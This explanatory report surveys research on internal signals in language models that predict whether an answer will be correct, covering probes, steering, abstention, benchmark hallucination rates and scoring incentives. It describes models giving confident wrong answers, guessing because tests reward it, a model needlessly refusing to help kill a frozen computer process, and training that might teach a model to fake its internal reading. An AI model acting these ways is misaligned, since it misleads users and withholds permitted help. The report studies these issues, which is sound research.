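# How a language model's expectation of success affects refusal, abstention and overconfident answers

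## What it means for a model to expect success, and why that could govern whether it answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text a small piece at a time and compute thousands of internal numbers as they do so. Some of these numbers partly predict whether the model's answer will be right. A success signal is any internal quantity that predicts whether the model's current answer or course of action will succeed. Saying that a model "expects" success means only that it has such a signal, not that it feels anything like hope. Researchers have begun to raise and lower these signals while a model runs, to see whether it then corrects itself less, refuses fewer harmless requests, or gives more wrong answers without a warning.

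Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, which is the practical problem behind this work. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models independently, contains factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer any of them. The firm measures guessing with a "hallucination rate", the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates for four leading models on October 28, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added two more on November 17.

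| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 50% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | October 2026 |

The rate is the percentage of a model's misses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions, and it mostly reflects how willing the model is to attempt questions. A model that attempts every question has a rate of 100% however accurate it is, because all its misses are wrong answers. Astra's rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false, and only Claude Fable 5.2 gets more of the questions right. Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and had a rate of 11%, so out of 100 questions it missed 42 and gave between four and five wrong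 answers. For Opus 5.5, the firm reported a net score of 48, meaning correct answers minus incorrect ones per hundred questions. Together with its 50% rate, that implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones, so Opus gets more right than Carbon but also several times as many wrong.

Guesses would do less harm if their wording showed that they were guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 142 factual questions. Each model got every question twice, once in full and once without its key name, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information, or declined, on 33.7% of the stripped questions and answered the rest. Removing the name raised their error rate on attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. Yet 75.3% of all wrong answers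 carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), so the wording was slightly informative. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have reduced hedging. Even so, a user who relied on tone to tell right answers from wrong ones would do only slightly better than chance. This is a reason to test whether a model's internals hold more information about its errors than its text does.

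### Reading a model's internals, and changing them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. This is one reason models have miscounted the Ds in the word. The model passes each token through a series of processing stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called an activation.

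An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, like north on a map. An activation's projection is a single number that measures how far it extends along the direction, like how far north a town lies. The most common way to find a direction is the difference in means, in which researchers average the activations from one set of examples, such as right answers, and subtract the average for a contrasting set, such as wrong answers. Two directions of this general type recur in the literature. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built the value axis from a guessing game, and Han, Chalmers and Izmailov derived the functional welfare axis from rewarded and punished moves in a maze.

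A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. To predict whether an answer is right, they train it on the activations from many answers, each labelled right or wrong, then test it on new ones. Researchers use steering to test whether this information affects the model's behaviour. While the model runs, they replace each activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction being tested and α sets the size of the change. If behaviour shifts consistently, the direction has some influence on it. If it doesn't, the model may not be using the information.

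Any such signal can be judged on calibration and discrimination, and it can do well on one but badly on the other. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. In the common weather-forecaster analogy, which Kalai and colleagues use, it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecast is 70%. Discrimination means ranking right answers above wrong ones. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between wet and dry days. One who says 99% before every wet day and 98% before every dry day discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

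The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56. For deciding which questions to answer, poor discrimination is harder to fix than scores that are too high, because rescaling can lower the scores but can't make them separate right answers from wrong ones.

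This report also distinguishes four behaviours. Refusal means declining to carry out a request for reasons of safety, policy or supposed inability, as when a user wants to kill a frozen computer process and the model replies that it cannot assist with killing. Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as in "I don't know". Sadi and colleagues also count a reply that only asks for clarification as abstention, which is sensible when the question doesn't specify who or what it is about. An overconfident answer is a wrong answer without any warning that it may be wrong. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because the birthday is in autumn. Backtracking means questioning or revising an earlier step in the model's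 own text, as in "Wait, 17 times 6 is 102, not 112."

### The value of a state

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has an exact notion of being on the right track. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, apply it to text. The state *s* is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The reward *r* is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The value of the state is the expected reward from that point on:

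V(s) = E[r | s]

Because *r* is either 0 or 1, this expectation is the probability that the model eventually succeeds. We can estimate it by having the model finish the same partial solution 100 times. If 70 of the endings are correct, the value is about 0.7. The value depends on both the model and the text, so the same partial proof has a higher value for a stronger model. It also changes as the model writes, rising when the model finds the key step and falling when it makes a mistake.

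A model's expectation of success is different from the probability it assigns to the next token. After a sign error in a calculation, the next symbol may be almost certain even though the chance of a correct result has fallen sharply. The reply to an easy question might open with "The", "It" or the answer itself, none of them especially likely, and still be nearly sure to end up right.

An equation that Xu and colleagues take from reinforcement learning makes the gap precise. For an idealised agent that trades reward against randomness in its choices,

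log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing token *a*, Q(s, a) is the value of the situation after choosing it, and τ sets how random the choices are. The formula subtracts out V(s), the value of the current state. (Strictly, Q and V are "soft" values, which include a bonus for randomness.) Suppose the only two possible next tokens have values of 0.9 and 0.8 in one situation, and 0.2 and 0.1 in another. The agent picks between them with identical odds in both, although one situation is promising and the other close to hopeless. Next-token probabilities at a single step therefore show how the options compare, but not how good any of them is.

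Real models only approximate such an agent, and Xu and colleagues offer the equation as motivation rather than proof. They also looked for the difference inside a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one probe to predict success on mathematics problems and another to predict the next token, then compared the 1% of neurons (single entries in the activation) that each probe relied on most. The overlap was 0.7%, against 0.5% expected by chance. This fits the idea that the model represents its chance of success separately from its next token. But Xu and colleagues do not establish how much the selected neurons would change if a probe were trained on a different set of answers. If two success probes would also pick rather different neurons, the low overlap is weaker evidence that the representations are separate.

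### When answering pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and minus *c* for a wrong one. A model whose best answer has probability *p* of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points from giving it. Abstaining yields zero, so answering pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

When there is no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. When c = 3, the threshold is 0.75. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.2, so the model should answer. The net score on AA-Omniscience weighs right and wrong answers equally, so c = 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

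Most tests set *c* to zero, and Kalai and colleagues think this explains much of why models guess when they are unsure. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on those, but they argue that developers tune models to do well on tests that give no credit for abstaining. They prove that when a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. So a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

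They checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, and even there an admission of ignorance could score below a passable answer containing a falsehood. Their remedy is to state the threshold *t* in the instructions of mainstream tests and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, the same rule turned round. A threshold of 0.9 goes with a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, apparently a slip, since the formula gives 3.)

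The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in actual models it explains. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two complementary explanations. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, though Kalai and colleagues fairly reply that a program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The other is that human raters, whose judgments shape later training, prefer responses that agree with them. Test incentives may push every developer towards guessing, but a developer's own training choices evidently matter a great deal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on much the same public tests, yet their models' rates on AA-Omniscience run from 4% to 59%. The incentives have also shifted somewhat since 2025, as Artificial Analysis now counts AA-Omniscience among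 the nine evaluations in its main index.

Whatever the penalty, a model can follow the threshold rule only if something inside it tracks *p*. The same reasoning applies beyond factual questions. If the zero for abstaining is replaced with the value of some other option, the rule is to continue when continuing has the higher expected reward and to switch otherwise. Switching could mean restarting a calculation or declining a task that looks bound to fail. Safety refusals fit less well, since a model may be able to do the harmful thing. They fit only if "success" means doing what training rewarded, which is different from being correct.

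### Three separable claims

The hypothesis combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model has a success signal, that this signal governs whether the model answers, and that developers could use this relationship.

1. The signal exists. Some quantity in the activations predicts whether this model will succeed from this point. A probe with a high AUROC supports the claim but does not settle it, because the probe may be picking up how hard a question looks, or how confident the text sounds.

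2. The model's behaviour depends on the signal. A model could carry an excellent estimate of its chances and guess regardless, as the test incentives would encourage. Only an intervention can tell, and it has to change abstention or backtracking without just damaging the model's output in general.

3. Changing the signal by training would make the model more honest, in the sense that it answers when it is likely to be right and warns or abstains when it is not. This does not follow even if the signal exists and drives behaviour. Suppose training lowered the signal on every question alike. The model would abstain more and its hallucination rate would probably fall, but it would also withhold many answers that it would have got right, and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, would drop with no gain in discrimination. Or training might teach the model to produce whatever internal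 reading earns reward, at which point the reading would no longer predict success.

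## Finding the signal: probes and contrast directions

To find a success signal, researchers collect text that a model has read or written, label some moments as going well and others as going badly, and look for something in the activations that separates the two. They choose which examples to contrast, which token to read, and which layer to read it from. Five research groups made these choices differently in 2025 and 2026. They differed most in the source of their labels: two used whether the answer was right, two used feedback or reward, and one used the model's own stated confidence. All five used open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

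### A direction worked by hand

Two numbers per activation are enough to show the method. Suppose that a model's activations average (3, 1) when it goes on to answer correctly and (1, 1) when it goes on to answer wrongly. The difference in means is

w = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

This direction runs along the first coordinate only. The second drops out because its average is the same in both groups.

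To score a new activation *h*, we measure how far it lies along *w* from the midpoint of the two averages, which is μ = (2, 1):

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

The length of *w*, written ‖w‖, is 2. For h = (2.5, 4), the difference from the midpoint is (0.5, 3). Its dot product with *w* is 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 1, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.5, on the success side. An activation of (1.2, 0) scores −0.8, on the failure side. AUROC depends only on the order of these scores, so it doesn't matter that they aren't probabilities.

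Some researchers instead use the cosine of the angle between *h* and *w*, which runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for identical ones. The activations (2.5, 4) and (2.5, 0) both score 0.5 by the formula above, but their cosines with *w* are 0.53 and 1, because the cosine also depends on the part of the activation perpendicular to *w*. Both group averages have positive cosines (0.95 for success and 0.71 for failure), so a cosine has to be compared with other cosines to indicate success.

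A difference in means picks up everything that differs on average between the groups. If the questions a model gets right are also shorter, the direction will partly encode length. Testing on new questions from the same collection won't expose the problem, since the short ones will again be easier. A different collection is a stricter test because length may not predict correctness there.

### Labels from right and wrong answers

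The most direct method is to test whether a model's activations predict the result after it has read a question but before it begins to answer. Anthropic researchers trained such a probe on proprietary models for *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) and did not release their code. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) applied the centroid formula above to six open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

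The researchers recorded each model's activation at the last token of the question, let it answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. The model always produced its most likely next token, so its answer to each question was fixed. To choose a layer, they set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and tested every second layer in the small models and every fourth in the large ones. Early layers were poor predictors of whether the answer would be right. Performance levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end.

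They then derived the direction from the remaining trivia questions and tested it on five other datasets. Three were factual: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The other two were short sums, such as 5 plus 2, and GSM8K, which contains multi-step grade-school word problems.

They compared the direction with two alternatives. One was to ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100%. The other was a classifier that predicted the model's success from the question's text alone. This classifier can learn whether certain topics or phrasings are hard for the model. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models. The direction and the text classifier were both trained only on trivia.

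| Test questions | Direction | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Short sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

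On trivia itself, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, so a good score there is weak evidence that a model has private information about its own abilities. The transfer results are much better evidence. On birth years and cities, the classifier lost much of its accuracy, and the direction beat both alternatives for every model. There were exceptions on other tasks. The classifier did better on Olympic medals for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's stated confidence predicted its success on short sums with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.84 for the direction.

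Every method failed on GSM8K. The difficulty seems to be that its problems take several steps. Arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle, because the trivia direction worked well on short sums. That result also counts against the suggestion by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that models may represent factual and arithmetical correctness along different directions. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Xu and colleagues used solved 93%. This suggests that the models in the probing study had little room to write out their working, which would make GSM8K an odd test of reasoning there.

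A direction drawn from GSM8K questions predicted success on other GSM8K questions reasonably well, so the activations did hold information about these problems, but along a different direction from the trivia one. The directions from the narrower collections were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, apart from those for cities and birth years. So each collection has a direction that predicts success on it, but only the one drawn from varied trivia transfers widely. That fits a general signal mixed with many local cues, which variety in the training questions would help to average out. The 70-billion-parameter model had the most consistent transfer, but it was the only model of that size, so it is hard to say whether scale was the reason.

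About 160 labelled questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. The questions that drew this reply had the lowest scores, below those the models answered incorrectly, as one would expect if a model abstains when its success signal is very low. However, the researchers had counted these replies as wrong answers when they found the direction, so the abstentions helped define what a low score was.

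Some wrong answers also scored high. One of the Mistral model's highest-scoring mistakes was giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Its highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. An internal signal can evidently be overconfident too, perhaps partly because the person in question is famous.

#### Following the value through an answer

A question-only probe makes one forecast per question, but the value of a state changes as the model writes. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a probe to make a forecast at every token. Theirs was a small neural network with two layers, which can combine activations in ways that a single direction can't. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning that compares each forecast with the next one:

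δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

At the end of the answer, the error is instead r − V(s_T), the gap between the actual result and the last forecast. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of rewards further ahead. If γ = 1 and the forecasts are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 during an answer that turns out to be correct (r = 1), the errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the sum of the squared errors, which is 0.18 here.

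Xu and colleagues could have more simply trained the forecast at every token on the final result. They avoided this because such a probe can do well by detecting hard questions, without using the solution. But their main test uses the forecast at the end of the prompt, before there is any solution, so a probe can still score well on it by detecting hard questions.

They next tested how much of the activation the probe needed. They ranked the neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on each one, then removed the lowest-ranked in stages. AUROC stayed roughly level even when less than 1% of the neurons remained. They named the remaining neurons "value neurons", after brain cells that respond to how valuable an outcome is. Sets of value neurons found with different datasets overlapped more than chance would predict, and so did sets from two models that had been trained further from the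 same base model.

The value neurons predicted correctness moderately well. Before the answer began, their AUROC averaged 0.67 across four small models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length, 0.60 for a linear probe on the whole activation, taken from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, and 0.52 for stated confidence. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, question length did nearly as well as the value neurons (0.68 against 0.71), and for the smallest model it did better (0.77 against 0.71). The value neurons had a clearer lead over length on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions (0.63 against 0.56). However, Xu and colleagues report the value neurons at the best level of pruning, which favors them over methods with no such setting to tune. Overall, there is only thin evidence that these neurons hold more than a rough measure of difficulty before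 the answer begins.

The choice of layer is another reason for doubt. The comparison used layers 2 to 4, near the start of the model, where Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found little that a direction could pick up. A more flexible probe may find information there that a single direction misses, but early layers are close to the raw text, so the probe could be using the question's surface features.

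The results were better at the end of the response, where AUROC mostly stayed above 0.8. A probe at that point can use the finished solution, including any visible confusion in it, which makes the forecast more useful for catching errors but less surprising.

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons whose activity tracks changes in value. They split answers into paragraphs and estimated the value at the end of each one from repeated completions. A paragraph that raised the value from 0.3 to 0.8 would have an error of +0.5, again with γ = 1. They kept only paragraphs where the value rose or fell by more than 0.3 and trained a second probe to predict the change. Here, too, a small fraction of neurons was nearly as informative as the full set. They call these neurons "dopamine neurons" because dopamine cells in the brain respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. In one example,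 a neuron's activity rose at the step that solved a problem, and in another it dropped at a logical error.

At every paragraph break, the model wrote four continuations and kept the one that this second probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the continuation was chosen at random. The six-point gain suggests that the probe can tell better steps from worse ones within the same problem, which it could not do from question length alone.

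### Labels from feedback in a guessing game

Jiang and colleagues used a game to build the value axis, without labelling any answers to real questions. In the game, a player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, ending with an exclamation mark or mentioning a musical instrument. The player receives +1 or −1 after each attempt and has up to five attempts before the next paragraph arrives. The criterion stays the same throughout, so a player who works it out can succeed on the first attempt at each later paragraph.

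Real games were noisy, so the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 300 games in the style of Qwen3-8B, the model under study, using 50 criteria. This let them choose when the player would discover the rule, which they set at a random point between the second and sixth paragraphs. They checked every rewrite against the criterion and regenerated any that didn't match the intended feedback. Qwen then processed the transcripts as if the player's turns were its own.

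The contrast comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose that the criterion is a dash and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The tokens before the dash form one group and the tokens after it form the other. For each game *c*, the researchers averaged the activations in each group and subtracted. They then averaged the results over all the games:

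v = (1/N) Σ_c (mean of h after the criterion is met − mean of h before)

N is the number of games. The score for a new text was the cosine between *v* and the activation at each token, averaged over the text.

The axis separated "after" tokens from "before" tokens with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22 on 25 criteria not used to build it. The researchers used layer 21 for most of their work. The axes from layers up to about 13 were nearly perpendicular to those from later layers, so whatever the axis captures settles midway through the network. This agrees with the layer pattern for the trivia direction.

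The high AUROC shows that the axis doesn't depend on particular criteria. It is weaker evidence that the axis measures expected success, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, even in the held-out games. The player has also already worked out the rule by the time it writes this paragraph, so its chance of success should be high even before the dash. At the dash the goal is met, which is not quite the same as a rise in the chance of meeting it.

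Jiang and colleagues also used the logit lens to check which next tokens the axis makes more likely. The top 30 are mixed. They include Chinese phrases for "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points", and the researchers describe many of the tokens as positive encouragement, but the first two entries mean "other issues" and "omission", and the fourth means "mining, etc."

#### Stated confidence, backtracking and code

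The better evidence comes from tests outside the game. Qwen attempted 455 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and the researchers then asked, "Do you think your answer is correct?" Projections on the value axis were higher when they filled in "yes" as the reply than when they filled in "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the axis doesn't just track the word "yes". The projection averaged over the ten tokens before the reply also separated problems on which the model would mostly reply "yes" from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. This AUROC measures agreement with the model's stated judgment of its answer, which can be wrong.

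To study backtracking, the researchers collected ten attempts at each problem and searched them for phrases such as "Wait", "Actually" and "I made a mistake". Of the 4,550 attempts, 1,584 contained at least one. Those attempts had lower projections on average, even compared with other attempts at the same distance into the text. The projection also fell sharply just before the phrase appeared. If it had fallen only afterwards, the drop might have been just a reaction to the word "Wait".

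The code test used 225 programming exercises, each with a correct solution and several damaged versions. The researchers presented each version as the model's own and averaged the projection over its tokens. On average, correct code scored higher than every kind of damaged code. The gap was 1.05 standard deviations for solutions with shuffled lines, 0.69 for solutions with variable names cut to single letters, and smaller still for real bugs and syntax errors. Shortening variable names doesn't change what a program does, yet it lowered the score more than real bugs did. The axis must therefore partly reflect how well-formed or familiar the code looks, and anyone using it to find faulty programs would be misled by working code that looks untidy.

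The last set of correlations comes from 57,432 real user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers measured projections at the token just before the model's reply. The prompts with the highest projections tended to ask for a specific piece of information from a supplied text in a fixed format. Such requests made up 33% of the top quarter and none of the bottom quarter. The lowest projections came from open-ended or politically sensitive prompts, including "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. "Success" is less clear-cut on the *Swan Lake* request because it has many acceptable answers, though it is hardly difficult or dangerous. The base model, before its training as a chatbot, showed no such pattern in the same analysis.

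### Labels from reward in a maze

In the guessing game, approval and disapproval appear in the text. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, instead trained models by reward and then examined what the rewarded moves had in common. They used a maze of emoji because they wanted a task with no built-in associations of good and bad. According to Han's LessWrong summary of the paper (2026), the tiles were a set square, a card index and a receipt. In the main version, the set square earned a reward, the card index earned a punishment, and the receipt was ordinary path. The researchers call these Gold, Mold and Path, but the models never saw those names.

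The task in *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) was entirely in text. Each turn, the model received its coordinates and the symbol to its north, east, south and west, and had to reply with a single letter. One of the models was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The rewards were +20 for Gold, −10 for Mold and −0.1 for each step on a Path tile, so the best policy was to reach Gold quickly and avoid Mold.

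After training, the researchers averaged the activations for trajectories that ended on each type of tile. Writing *a* for these averages, the reward vector is

v_Gold = a_Gold − mean(a_Mold, a_Path)

and the punishment vector swaps Gold and Mold. They computed the same two vectors in the model before its maze training, as a control.

The trained vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Africa's *functional-wellbeing*, a public set of replication files, gives the original cosine as −0.85. Some of that opposition comes from how the vectors are calculated. With only Gold and Mold trajectories, each vector would be the other with its sign reversed, and the cosine would be −1 whatever the model had learned. Han and colleagues included the Path trajectories for this reason. Even with Path included, the formula would give a cosine of −0.5 if the three averages were equally far apart, with no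 order from bad to good. The baseline for comparison is therefore nearer −0.5 than 0, and the reported cosine is more negative than that.

In a reply below the summary, Han reports a more convincing check, subtracting only the Path average from the Gold and Mold averages. If the three averages formed an equilateral triangle, the two resulting vectors would now have a cosine of +0.5, but they still pointed in opposite directions. Path lies somewhere between Gold and Mold, though Han describes the arrangement as "more of a triangle than a straight line".

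Africa, who was also one of the researchers behind *No Answer Needed*, is repeating the experiment with the original maze and training method. The results so far are mixed:

| Model | Cosine of reward and punishment vectors | Maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 | faithful copy of the original |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.86 | mastered the maze |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 | did not master the maze |

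The 14-billion-parameter model closely matches the original. Its cosine was +0.15 early in training, so the opposition appeared as it learned. The 4-billion-parameter model's cosine of −0.54 is weaker evidence than it looks, because three unordered groups would produce about the same value. Africa suggests that the axis appears in models that master the task. Three models can't establish this, particularly when the one that failed also comes from a different family. These figures are averages over the late layers only. In early layers the cosine was strongly negative for every model because Gold and Mold are different emoji.

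#### Present before the maze

Han and colleagues argue that the maze training uses an axis the model already had. In the control, vectors computed from the untrained model don't have the same properties. This is consistent with their claim if the axis exists before training but isn't yet connected to the maze. Averaging maze activations would then reveal the axis only after the model has learned to associate a card index with a bad outcome.

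Han and colleagues found evidence for this by adding vectors from the trained model to the untrained one, which changed its sentiment, backtracking, refusal and stated confidence. They saw such effects even in models that had only been pretrained. They repeated the work with other model families and sizes, different training algorithms, and the rewards swapped between emoji. The swap matters most because it shows that the results don't depend on some hidden meaning of the card index emoji. The effects also largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example moves. So training may only need to make one outcome the goal, with or without reward.

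The vectors are also loosely related to emotion words. Williams reports a cosine of +0.12 between the maze axis and a direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. That is low, but two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The reward vector fell on the pleasant side and the punishment vector on the unpleasant side, while the control vectors did not separate this way.

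The key evidence for a success signal comes from questions unrelated to mazes. On mathematics problems and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, activations extended further along the reward vector when the model's answer was right and further along the punishment vector when it was wrong. This held in untrained models too. Han and colleagues then sorted the answers into bins by confidence and found the same difference within each bin. If the axis only reflected the model's confidence, right and wrong answers with equal confidence should have had equal projections. This is a good test, but its strength depends on the width of the bins. Answers in a 60–80% bin still differ in confidence, and the right ones will tend to have higher confidence.

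It is also unclear whether the axis represents degrees of value. A state's value can be anything from 0 to 1, but the maze vectors contrast endings. When a reader asked whether trajectories with a higher total reward also lie further along the axis, Han expected that they would but had not yet tested it.

### Labels from the model's own confidence

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) labelled their examples by asking the model. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. These models tend to reach an answer and then keep checking it. In 84% to 89% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but on average it proposed that answer five to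 nine times before stopping.

Each proposal is a natural place to measure the model's confidence. The researchers used another language model to find the proposals, with an average precision of 0.89 against their own labels. After each one, they inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the probability of each digit as the next token. They used the expected value as the score, which is finer-grained than the single digit the model would have written. For example, if the model gave 8 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.2, its confidence would be 4 + 2.1 + 1 = 7.1.

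They split the proposals at the median score and drew 100 from each half. The confidence direction is the average activation for the high-scoring group minus the average for the low-scoring group, measured at the last token of the inserted words. They computed a direction at two points in every layer and later chose among these directions by how well each worked for steering.

The direction hardly depended on the questions. Within each model, directions from the five datasets had cosines of at least 0.85 with one another, whereas the correctness directions of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues were mostly near perpendicular across narrow datasets. The comparison isn't fair, because Cheng and colleagues always read the activation at the end of the same sentence, just before a digit. Much of what their directions share could therefore come from the task of choosing a number. They partly addressed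 this by asking for confidence from 1 to 100, and as "low", "medium" or "high", and found that the direction held up under the different wordings.

They then tested the direction at the proposals, where no confidence question appears. They wanted to see whether it predicted if the model would stop there, making the proposal final, or go on checking. They measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. On a test set of 500 proposals, half of them final, the highest possible correlation was 0.87.

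| Correlation with stopping | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | DeepSeek R1 Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on the confidence direction | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Stated confidence | 0.33 | 0.26 | – |

For Olmo and Qwen, the direction predicted stopping better than the stated confidence the researchers had built it from. The difference was largest in responses that ended in a wrong answer, where stated confidence was almost unrelated to stopping (0.09 and −0.03) but the projection onto the direction still predicted it (0.36 and 0.58). A single stated confidence is noisy, and averaging over 200 proposals may have removed much of the noise.

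The failure in the third model is harder to explain. Its projections correlated with the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar, as they did in the other two models (between −0.46 and −0.68). But they had no relation to whether the model stopped. Cheng and colleagues point out that Olmo and Qwen had been trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, while the third model had been trained to imitate another model's responses. Reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, but the three models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't confirm this.

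The researchers also built a direction from the model's behaviour, by subtracting the average activation at proposals where the model carried on from the average at proposals where it stopped. As expected from its construction, this direction correlated with stopping, at about 0.80. But its cosine with the confidence direction averaged only 0.03 in the layers around the one they used, so being confident and being about to stop are largely separate in these models' activations. In some responses, the model decides to stop without much confidence, ending with a line such as "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with" the current answer.

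## Checking what the direction measures

A direction can predict right answers without measuring expected success. Easy questions tend to get answers that are correct, consistent, firmly worded and satisfying to users, so a direction that tracks any of these properties will have a fairly high AUROC. To determine whether a direction measures expected success or something else, researchers need cases where the two differ. There are at least six alternatives to test: actual correctness, uncertainty over the next words, agreement among repeated answers, a tendency to say "yes", general positivity, and user approval.

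### Correctness, uncertainty and agreement

Of the other things the direction might measure, actual correctness is the closest to expected success, because a good forecast matches it most of the time. The two differ when a model is confidently wrong. When the Mistral model got A. A. Milne's birth year wrong by a decade, its activation still scored high on the correctness direction, which fits expected success better than actual correctness. One example is weak evidence, so the control is to collect many questions that a model gets wrong with high confidence and see how they score. Comparing the signal with the results of many attempts, rather than one, also helps. Repeated attempts from the same partial solution all start from the same activations, so the signal at that point is the same for the attempts that succeed and those that fail, and at best it can match the share that succeed.

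The usual measure of uncertainty over the next word is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

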